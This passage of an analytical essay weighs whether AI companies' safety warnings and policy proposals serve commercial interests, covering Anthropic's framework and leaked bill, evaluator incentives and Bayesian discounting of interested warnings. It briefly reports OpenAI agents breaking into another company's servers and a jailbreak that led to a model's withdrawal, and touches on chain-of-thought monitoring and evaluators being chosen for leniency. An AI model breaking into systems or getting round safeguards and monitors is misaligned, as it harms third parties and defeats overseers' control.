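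In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out a different problem with thresholds. A line drawn at today's most advanced models will later cover a much broader range of models, including those of smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Anthropic's revenue condition, which would rise with inflation, largely addresses this problem. The opposite error, failing to cover models as capable as those covered today, is harder to avoid. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year, or fivefold, so a developer could match this year's 10²⁵-operation model next year with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the line. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

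Size thresholds do not help large developers of open-weight models. Under one of the framework's options, the government could act against a developer if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed vendor can lower that risk by filtering requests and banning suspicious customers. Ball notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. Malicious users can also remove the built-in safeguards, often with very little computing power. Anthropic promises the same standards for equally capable models, but a closed vendor has more ways to meet them, so two such models could get different verdicts. Whether this difference is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are.

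Another provision has a more obvious commercial use. Anthropic wants official channels through which large developers can report unauthorised distillation to the government and to one another. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a rival cheaply copy some of the original model's abilities. The provision also has a safety purpose, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but a vendor would want the same protection even if its models were completely harmless.

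### How the framework became a weaker bill

The two June plans differed most over who could stop a model. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, was modelled on aviation safety and let the government block or reverse a release. Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft bill, narrower than its June plan in several ways, which Politico obtained and reported on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists the state rules the bill would override.

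| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, too little access for the evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
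| Who can block it | A government agency, either directly or through a court | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Evaluators | Government ratings, possible licences, random assignment in high-stakes cases | Registration with the Commerce Department; companies may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State law | Congress should override it only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

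Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would not let the government regulate a model likely to kill only a few people, and that it ignored AI-powered fraud. The first objection is overstated, because the threshold applies to blocking a model, and Anthropic has said that companies would remain liable for harm and that the government would keep its export controls. But the threshold is high. The law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed came near it.

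The override is more revealing than the threshold. Anthropic's draft would have replaced parts of three state laws that the company says it advocated for: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Even if each law cost Anthropic a separate $5 million a year in paperwork, escaping all three would save it only about 0.02% of its revenue. A company would gain much more from preventing the stricter laws that states might pass next. Anthropic had taken a different public position in 2025, when Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reported that he did so because the ban would have left the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, advised that any override be "surgical".

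Others proposed trading state laws for a federal one before Anthropic did. A draft by two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged the draft the best federal plan so far but thought the override made it harmful on balance. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and it became the usual point of comparison for Anthropic's bill.

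### Mowshowitz's criticism and Anthropic's reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually takes warnings about AI very seriously, was scathing about the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that it had weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act and went further in overriding the states, at a time when political support for regulation was growing. He concluded that Anthropic was protecting its business and feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. He had not yet read the full bill and relied largely on people who had.

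One of them, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, described how the provisions would work together. State authorities would lose the power to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail that nothing short of a suspension would prevent an imminent catastrophe. The judge would owe the department's view no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, judged the draft by Anthropic's own June standard and concluded that the draft was too weak to justify any override.

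Bullock was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had proposed, and he liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules, but thought this might be because a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Fear of abuse and a wish to avoid regulation would lead to much the same bill, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which of them shaped it.

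Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly, and thezvi reprinted his statement with answers. Cimino wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would revise the section on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a government might misuse it. He said the casualty and damage figures came directly from California law.

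The last point is accurate but incomplete. In SB 53, those figures help define the catastrophic risks a company must plan for and the incidents it must report. Anthropic's draft used them as a condition for stopping a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. A threshold that makes sense for safety planning may be far too high for deciding whether to stop a model in an emergency.

Mowshowitz's main answer was that the government should suspend a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, reversing the draft's order. Cimino had compared the draft to workplace safety law, and Mowshowitz pointed out that officials enforcing that law can get a temporary order without notifying the company. But he welcomed a change Cimino had also stressed, which would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its public release. Much of the harm feared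 from loss of control could happen before a release, so this is a real constraint for Anthropic to accept.

These critics accused Anthropic of asking for rules that would be too lenient on itself, and such rules would be just as lenient on OpenAI and Google. None of the critics complained that the bill would crush start-ups.

### Sacks, Baker and Amodei

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the opposite accusation in October 2025, writing on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for a frenzy of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* had also described the bill as an attempt to keep the burden off smaller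 providers.

The Indian Express (2026) reported that the argument resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fed a public backlash, especially against data centres, and that he had lost the argument over regulation. Amodei replied that Baker offered a false choice between spreading AI widely without rules and concentrating it in a few companies through rules. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Sacks responded that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

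Sacks can have a case even if start-ups don't pay for compliance. A start-up that builds its product on a free open-weight model would suffer if a rule discouraged large developers from releasing such models. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, once an agency exists and the largest companies know its staff. And he is right that the industry has money to spend. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. However, a lot of the money comes from companies that oppose regulation. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections, which Mowshowitz counts as anti-regulation spending, and later took $25 million back.

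Amodei's best evidence is his competitors' behaviour. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, applied to the largest developers, and the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the technology industry fought it hard. Established companies that expected a safety law to protect them from newcomers would have had reason to welcome it. The leaked draft weakens Amodei's argument, because a company that wanted firm limits on corporate power would not normally make them so hard to use. It also weakens Sacks's argument, because a company hoping to exclude rivals would ask for strict and expensive rules.

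Some people use "moat" to mean an advantage that doesn't involve law. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said the largest AI companies were building a wall by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers. Exempting small companies from the rules would not reduce that kind of advantage.

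### What studies of capture have found

Most of the 17 AI policy specialists interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of rules against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying alone did not count. They conducted the interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and policy organisations, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

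One of the doubters said that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not succeeded in selling their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic now takes in about $17 billion a quarter. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is still a good argument at the top of the market. A former congressional staffer described the tactic that Dickinson warns about, in which a large company avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

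The interviewees most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (in 15 of the 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and interviews can show what informed people believe about the companies' influence but can't measure that influence.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work can help a company avoid regulation. They write that companies describe evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability, but describe the science as too immature to support binding law. Further research then strengthens the voluntary system while binding law is still delayed. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to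 SB 1047, where he called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Open-weight developers and their allies have used a similar approach. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and the final law contains an exemption. A coalition that includes Meta and IBM sought exceptions in SB 1047. Yew and Judge do not argue that safety tests or open models are useless, and their examples do not show how much the companies' arguments changed any law. Anthropic has changed its position since 2024. It still describes AI evaluation as a young discipline in its framework, but now proposes to make outside evaluation compulsory within six months of a law's passage.

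*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined one way companies might influence AI rules, which is by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. It collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that businesses' comments contained less of this evidence than other people's. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

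Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This does not rule out capture by other means, because a company with private access to officials has less need to put its evidence in a public comment. The results also suggest a division of labour between companies and trade associations, which usually represent companies and cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did.

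### Evaluators as a second industry

A law that requires outside evaluation creates customers for evaluators, just as a screening mandate creates customers for firms that check DNA orders. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, evaluators would share $50 million. That sum would matter far more to a small research organisation than to an AI vendor, so evaluators have a stronger financial reason than vendors to support the requirement. Evaluators would also depend on few customers. One with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if it upset one of them and that client left. Yew and Judge compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a strong incentive to rate them generously.

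In September the Associated Press found that the AI companies planned to write the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, who formerly led the US government's AI testing centre, noted that they were not asking for more oversight from that centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so his employer stands to gain from outside audits. Even so, he was unsure what the companies meant by "embedded" evaluators, and whether the terms of access would leave them independent. Auditors of company accounts can cite established standards when a client objects, but no universal standards exist for testing the safety of AI systems, according to Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute.

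Anthropic's framework warns against "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common fund could pay them, and they could publish their disagreements with the developer. The leaked draft required auditors only to register. Bullock thought licensing was the bare minimum, because without it auditors would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping.

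The most developed plan for such an industry is *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It proposes that the government decide what results it wants, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could set requirements, inspect and impose penalties. The regulators would compete for customers, while the government would audit them and could hold them to its goals.

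Clark's company, Anthropic, would be a customer of the private regulators and might also supply them, since the two authors expect regulators to use AI in their work. This is a weak reason to suspect the proposal, because *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) made the same argument when Clark worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. The more serious worry is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. The plan relies on government licences and audits to prevent that, but Anthropic's draft bill left out the licences. Bova and colleagues found that how the government pays the regulators also matters.

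Under Ball's alternative, developers could choose to submit to a government-authorised private body, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection could be worth far more to a large vendor than certification costs, while a company that could not afford to take part would go without it. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, states that compliance should not give a company immunity.

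The United States is about to try outside auditing without a law requiring it. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary and cover six very large companies, so they impose no direct costs on start-ups. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first contracts will therefore show how much independence the companies are willing to give auditors when no standard requires it, especially in the terms on who can dismiss the auditor and whether the auditor may publish findings the client dislikes.

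## How far to discount a warning from an interested company

A company's warning can be true even if the company has a financial motive for giving it, but the motive makes the warning weaker evidence because the company might have said the same thing if there were no danger. How far to discount the warning depends mainly on how likely the company would have been to give it in that case.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

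Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows more and wants a somewhat different outcome. The listener can usually learn something, but less as their interests diverge.

Suppose the danger from a model is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The public wants a response that matches the danger, while the vendor wants one 10 points stronger. If the public believed exact figures, the vendor would add 10 to each. Once the public learned to subtract 10, the vendor would add 20, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

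In Crawford and Sobel's model, the vendor can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The public responds with the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the vendor would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both. It prefers the weaker response when the danger is below 30 and the stronger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the vendor wanted a response only 5 points stronger than the danger warrants, it could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. If it wanted a response at least 25 points stronger, the public could learn nothing from its warning.

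"Below 30" is a more precise statement than "above 30". Reassurance from a company that leans towards alarm is therefore more informative than its warnings, and the reverse is true for a company that leans towards calm. AI vendors only partly fit this model, because they sometimes gain from alarm and sometimes from calm, and outsiders can check some of their claims. The model fits best when a vendor makes a prediction about future weapons without supporting evidence.

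Actions can be better evidence than words. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that an expensive action can reveal something about a person if it would not be worth the expense for everyone. For an AI vendor that takes a precaution, the condition is roughly this:

*gain from being believed < cost of the precaution < gain from being believed + value placed on preventing the harm*

If a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to an AI company and holding back a model costs $300 million, one that cared only about profit would release the model. A company that also valued preventing the harm at more than $200 million would hold it back. Both would take a precaution that cost $50 million, so taking it doesn't show which kind of company it is. Even a very costly precaution shows only that the company believes its warning, which could still be wrong about the biology.

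### From 30% to 39%, or to 77%

Suppose 300 of 1,000 alleged dangers are real, and a vendor would warn about 90% of the real ones and 60% of the others. It would issue 690 warnings, 270 about real dangers and 420 about the others. Hearing a warning should therefore raise the probability that a danger is real from 30% to about 39%.

Now suppose an outside tester would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The tester would warn about 240 real dangers and 70 others, and 240 out of 310 is about 77%. The tester misses more real dangers than the vendor does, but its warnings are much better evidence because it gives so few false alarms. The general rule is:

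*probability after a warning = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]*

Here *p* is the starting probability, *a* is the chance of a warning if the danger is real, and *b* is the chance of one if it is not. All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI vendors warn about dangers that do not exist, and readers who start from different probabilities will end in different places:

| Starting probability | After the vendor's warning | After the outside tester's warning |
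|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 47% |
| 30% | 39% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 89% |

How much a warning should raise the probability that a danger is real depends heavily on the vendor's rate of false alarms. If the probability starts at 30%, cutting that rate from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the probability after the warning from 39% to 56%. If the vendor were as likely to warn about an unreal danger as about a real one, the probability would stay at 30%, which amounts to ignoring the warning completely. A critic who concludes from the vendor's motive that the danger is unreal has gone further than ignoring the warning, and has made the opposite mistake to trusting it too much.

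The same method applies to a company that benefits when people are not worried. If a chip seller would offer reassurance with probability 0.9 when there is no danger and 0.6 when there is, its reassurance should lower the probability of danger only from 30% to 22%. Silence from the vendor in the example would lower it further, to about 10%, because that vendor seldom stays silent about a real danger.

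The probability rises to 84% if the vendor and the tester both warn after reaching their views separately, but stays at 39% if the tester only repeated the vendor. Much of the argument about AI companies' sincerity is therefore about whether the other people who worry are independent of those companies.

### Scott Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the stories of a corporate plot are all "clearly false". His reasons were that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

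For evidence from outside experts, Alexander first cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

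This is good evidence that people who don't sell AI share the worry. It is harder to show that they are "just as concerned", because that would require asking company staff the same questions. Former employees are a poor sample, since those who leave out of fear are more likely to speak publicly than those who leave for a better job. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he was not a complete outsider when he formed his view. Few AI researchers know much about growing viruses, so the survey is much better evidence for general worry about AI than for any particular claim about biological weapons.

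Alexander's evidence on the leaders' past is stronger. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about how to get competing AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business.

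These dates make it very unlikely that the three men invented the danger to sell a product. But money can later influence which parts of a sincere belief a person stresses, or which remedy they favour. Altman's 2015 post already expressed the hope that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". That remedy is convenient for anyone who then founds an AI company, because they are likely to count their own company among the good guys.

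There is some evidence that commercial interest influences research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial interest is at most part of the explanation.

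The stock market's reaction supports the claim that a plot would be foolish. Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Two days later, the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.7% in early trading and an index of chip companies fell 6%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%. The political response would also have disappointed a plotter. Senator Bernie Sanders cited an Anthropic researcher's resignation in support of a bill to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would hurt Anthropic far more than a modest licensing rule would help it.

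Even so, a warning that hurts the whole industry may help one company in it. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the US housing crash, argued that a slowdown would protect the leading American companies from Chinese and open-source developers, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. People also make plans that fail, so if a scheme would be foolish, it is less likely that someone tried it, but still possible.

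The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which they would probably not do if such talk were marketing. This is reasonable, but a company that wanted to use the subject commercially might also want to control the wording. The discouragement also doesn't always work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and kept his job.

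### Independent groups that share funders with Anthropic

Some of the outside voices are financially closer to Anthropic than they look. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The political commentator Alexander Muse, on Amuse on X, lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund associated with Tallinn, recommended in 2025:

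- $516,000 for Encode AI
- $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute
- more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads

Readers can check these sums in the fund's published recommendations. Muse raised them because Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, were among the first to share the resignation message that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon posted on 8 September 2026. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

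Money from an Anthropic shareholder is a reason to doubt that these groups are fully independent, but only a weak reason to think they serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Some of them want rules that would lower the value of Tallinn's shares, and Calvin was one of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's leaked bill. A more likely problem is that a donor convinced of the danger chooses groups that already agree with him, so one opinion repeated by ten groups may be mistaken for ten independent opinions.

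Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the much stronger accusation that Anthropic and its associates control the institutions that would audit AI. The record of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not fit this accusation well. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, which was awkward for a company promising to slow down. But METR depends on the companies for access, which could make it cautious in ways that outsiders would not see.

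Shared funding will probably become more common. Leicht expected in *The Flood* that many AI company employees would spend their new wealth from stock market listings on safety politics, where only a handful of advocacy organisations were ready to receive it. Readers can allow for this by counting groups with the same main funder as one source, unless a group has made its own measurements. In the example above, a warning from a group that would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if not would raise the probability of danger from 39% to 56%. If the group merely passed on the vendor's warning, the probability would stay at 39%.

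### Timing around a stock market listing

If a company warned to raise its share price, we would expect its warnings to become more frequent before a share sale and less frequent afterwards. NDTV's *'The Big Short' Investor Michael Burry Feels Neither SpaceX Nor Tesla* (2026) reports that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a listing by early June 2026. The timing looks suspicious because the letter on DNA screening, the policy framework and Amodei's September essay all came between then and the November listing.

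Other facts weaken the suspicion. Amodei had been warning for 13 years, so some of his warnings would have come shortly before a listing whenever it took place. The September essay also frightened investors at a bad time for a company about to sell shares. Amodei continued his warnings after the listing. In another essay on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, he said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is only mild evidence of sincerity, since the founders still could not sell most of their shares.

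Burry called the September warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. That explanation fits OpenAI, whose sales fell short of its plans, better than Anthropic, which took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first two combined. Burry also had money at stake. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic's IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reports that he held put options, which gain value when prices fall. He had also said that markets "should tank hard" to prevent both companies' listings.

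### The June 2026 order and other costs

Anthropic's most visible loss came from the government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

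The government gave national security as the reason for its directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, but the company understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the directive to an Amazon researcher's finding, which Amazon's chief executive passed to officials. Amazon had reason to keep quiet because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so its report deserves more weight than the same report from a competitor would.

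The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. Rozenshtein called the facts murky. He also noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so officials may have had motives of their own.

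The Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The withdrawal shows that talk of danger can cost a vendor money, but it is not a costly signal, because Anthropic did not choose it. Anthropic's response is more revealing. In April it had stressed how dangerous a Mythos model's hacking abilities were. In June, with its own product off the market, it argued that the risks from Fable 5 were comparable to those of models already on sale. Both statements can be true, since Fable 5 had safeguards and the April model was dangerous because of what it could do without them.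 But Anthropic's emphasis again matched its interest, which this time favoured reassurance.

Costs that a company chooses to bear are better evidence. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for two months, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it says has real costs with customers. The six-week training delay may be costly too, but outsiders can't easily tell how long the company would have waited anyway. Amodei's own comparison suggests that the sacrifice is limited. He told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour, up from 60 before, but might choose 90, which would still be 50% faster than before.

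### What companies ask for in private

A company that sincerely warns of a risk should ask for similar rules in public and in private. Anthropic did poorly on this test in October, when its leaked bill was weaker than the framework it had published in June. Amodei's essay of 30 November moved back towards the stronger position. According to Hot Air's summary, he proposed that the government should be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process. The next text Anthropic's lobbyists show Congress will be a better guide to what the company wants than either essay.

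### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A company that punishes employees for raising safety concerns gives outsiders reason to distrust its reassurances. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping AI systems under human control. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They feared that new model designs would write down less of their reasoning.

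OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and denied firing them for raising concerns. OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its latest model to The Information, a technology news site. It suspected that the details had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers.

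The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives their side in detail. Security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Korbak called this normal security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI said using the messaging app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and he had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang said the company had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had opened it by mistake and reported it immediately, and had asked the company months earlier to remove her access.

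Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. No public document settles who is right. A new model's design is a valuable trade secret, but it also determines how well people can monitor the model, so OpenAI could have been protecting a real secret and still have discouraged useful safety work. Anthropic also tells its staff not to discuss model designs with METR.

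OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers who had publicly expressed alarm is hard to reconcile with the theory that the company wants to advertise danger. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes one of them, Balesni, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. If the researchers are right about why they were fired, OpenAI was trying to keep a danger quiet. Its treatment of outside evaluators will help show whether it does so more generally. OpenAI later disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit worked inside the company, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

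### Drug trials and the ozone layer

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interest affects research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

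The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of method, and they were better at keeping participants and staff from knowing who received which treatment. Companies may have gotten more favorable results in ways those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, if companies mostly pay to test products that are likely to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so it makes sense to read a vendor's data before its summary.

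The review allows a rough estimate of the discount for a vendor's published experiment. Suppose a vendor ran the same experiment as the outside tester but reported danger 1.27 times as often, and all the additional warnings were false. The probability of danger after a warning would fall from 77% to 61%, still far above the 39% for a vendor's bare statement. The discount could well be larger in AI, because drug companies face regulators and established trial rules, while AI vendors mostly design their own tests.

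The history of the ozone layer shows why a reader shouldn't reject a warning just because a company gains from it. DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the company disputed the evidence for years. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont expected to profit because limits would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which it was well placed to sell.

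DuPont had a commercial motive for warning about CFCs, but the danger was real. Countries agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and a UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. DuPont's earlier reassurances, rather than its warnings, were misleading. As late as March 1988, its chairman told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Weeks later, after a new scientific review, the company promised to stop making CFCs. People would have done best to ignore DuPont throughout and follow the atmospheric measurements. However, one case cannot show how often self-interested warnings are right, and no instrument can measure AI risk the way instruments measure ozone.

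### The procedure applied to one claim

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with existing biological weapons. A reader could assess that claim in five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that an experiment could contradict it. One version is that the model makes a novice at least twice as likely to complete the necessary laboratory work as the internet alone.
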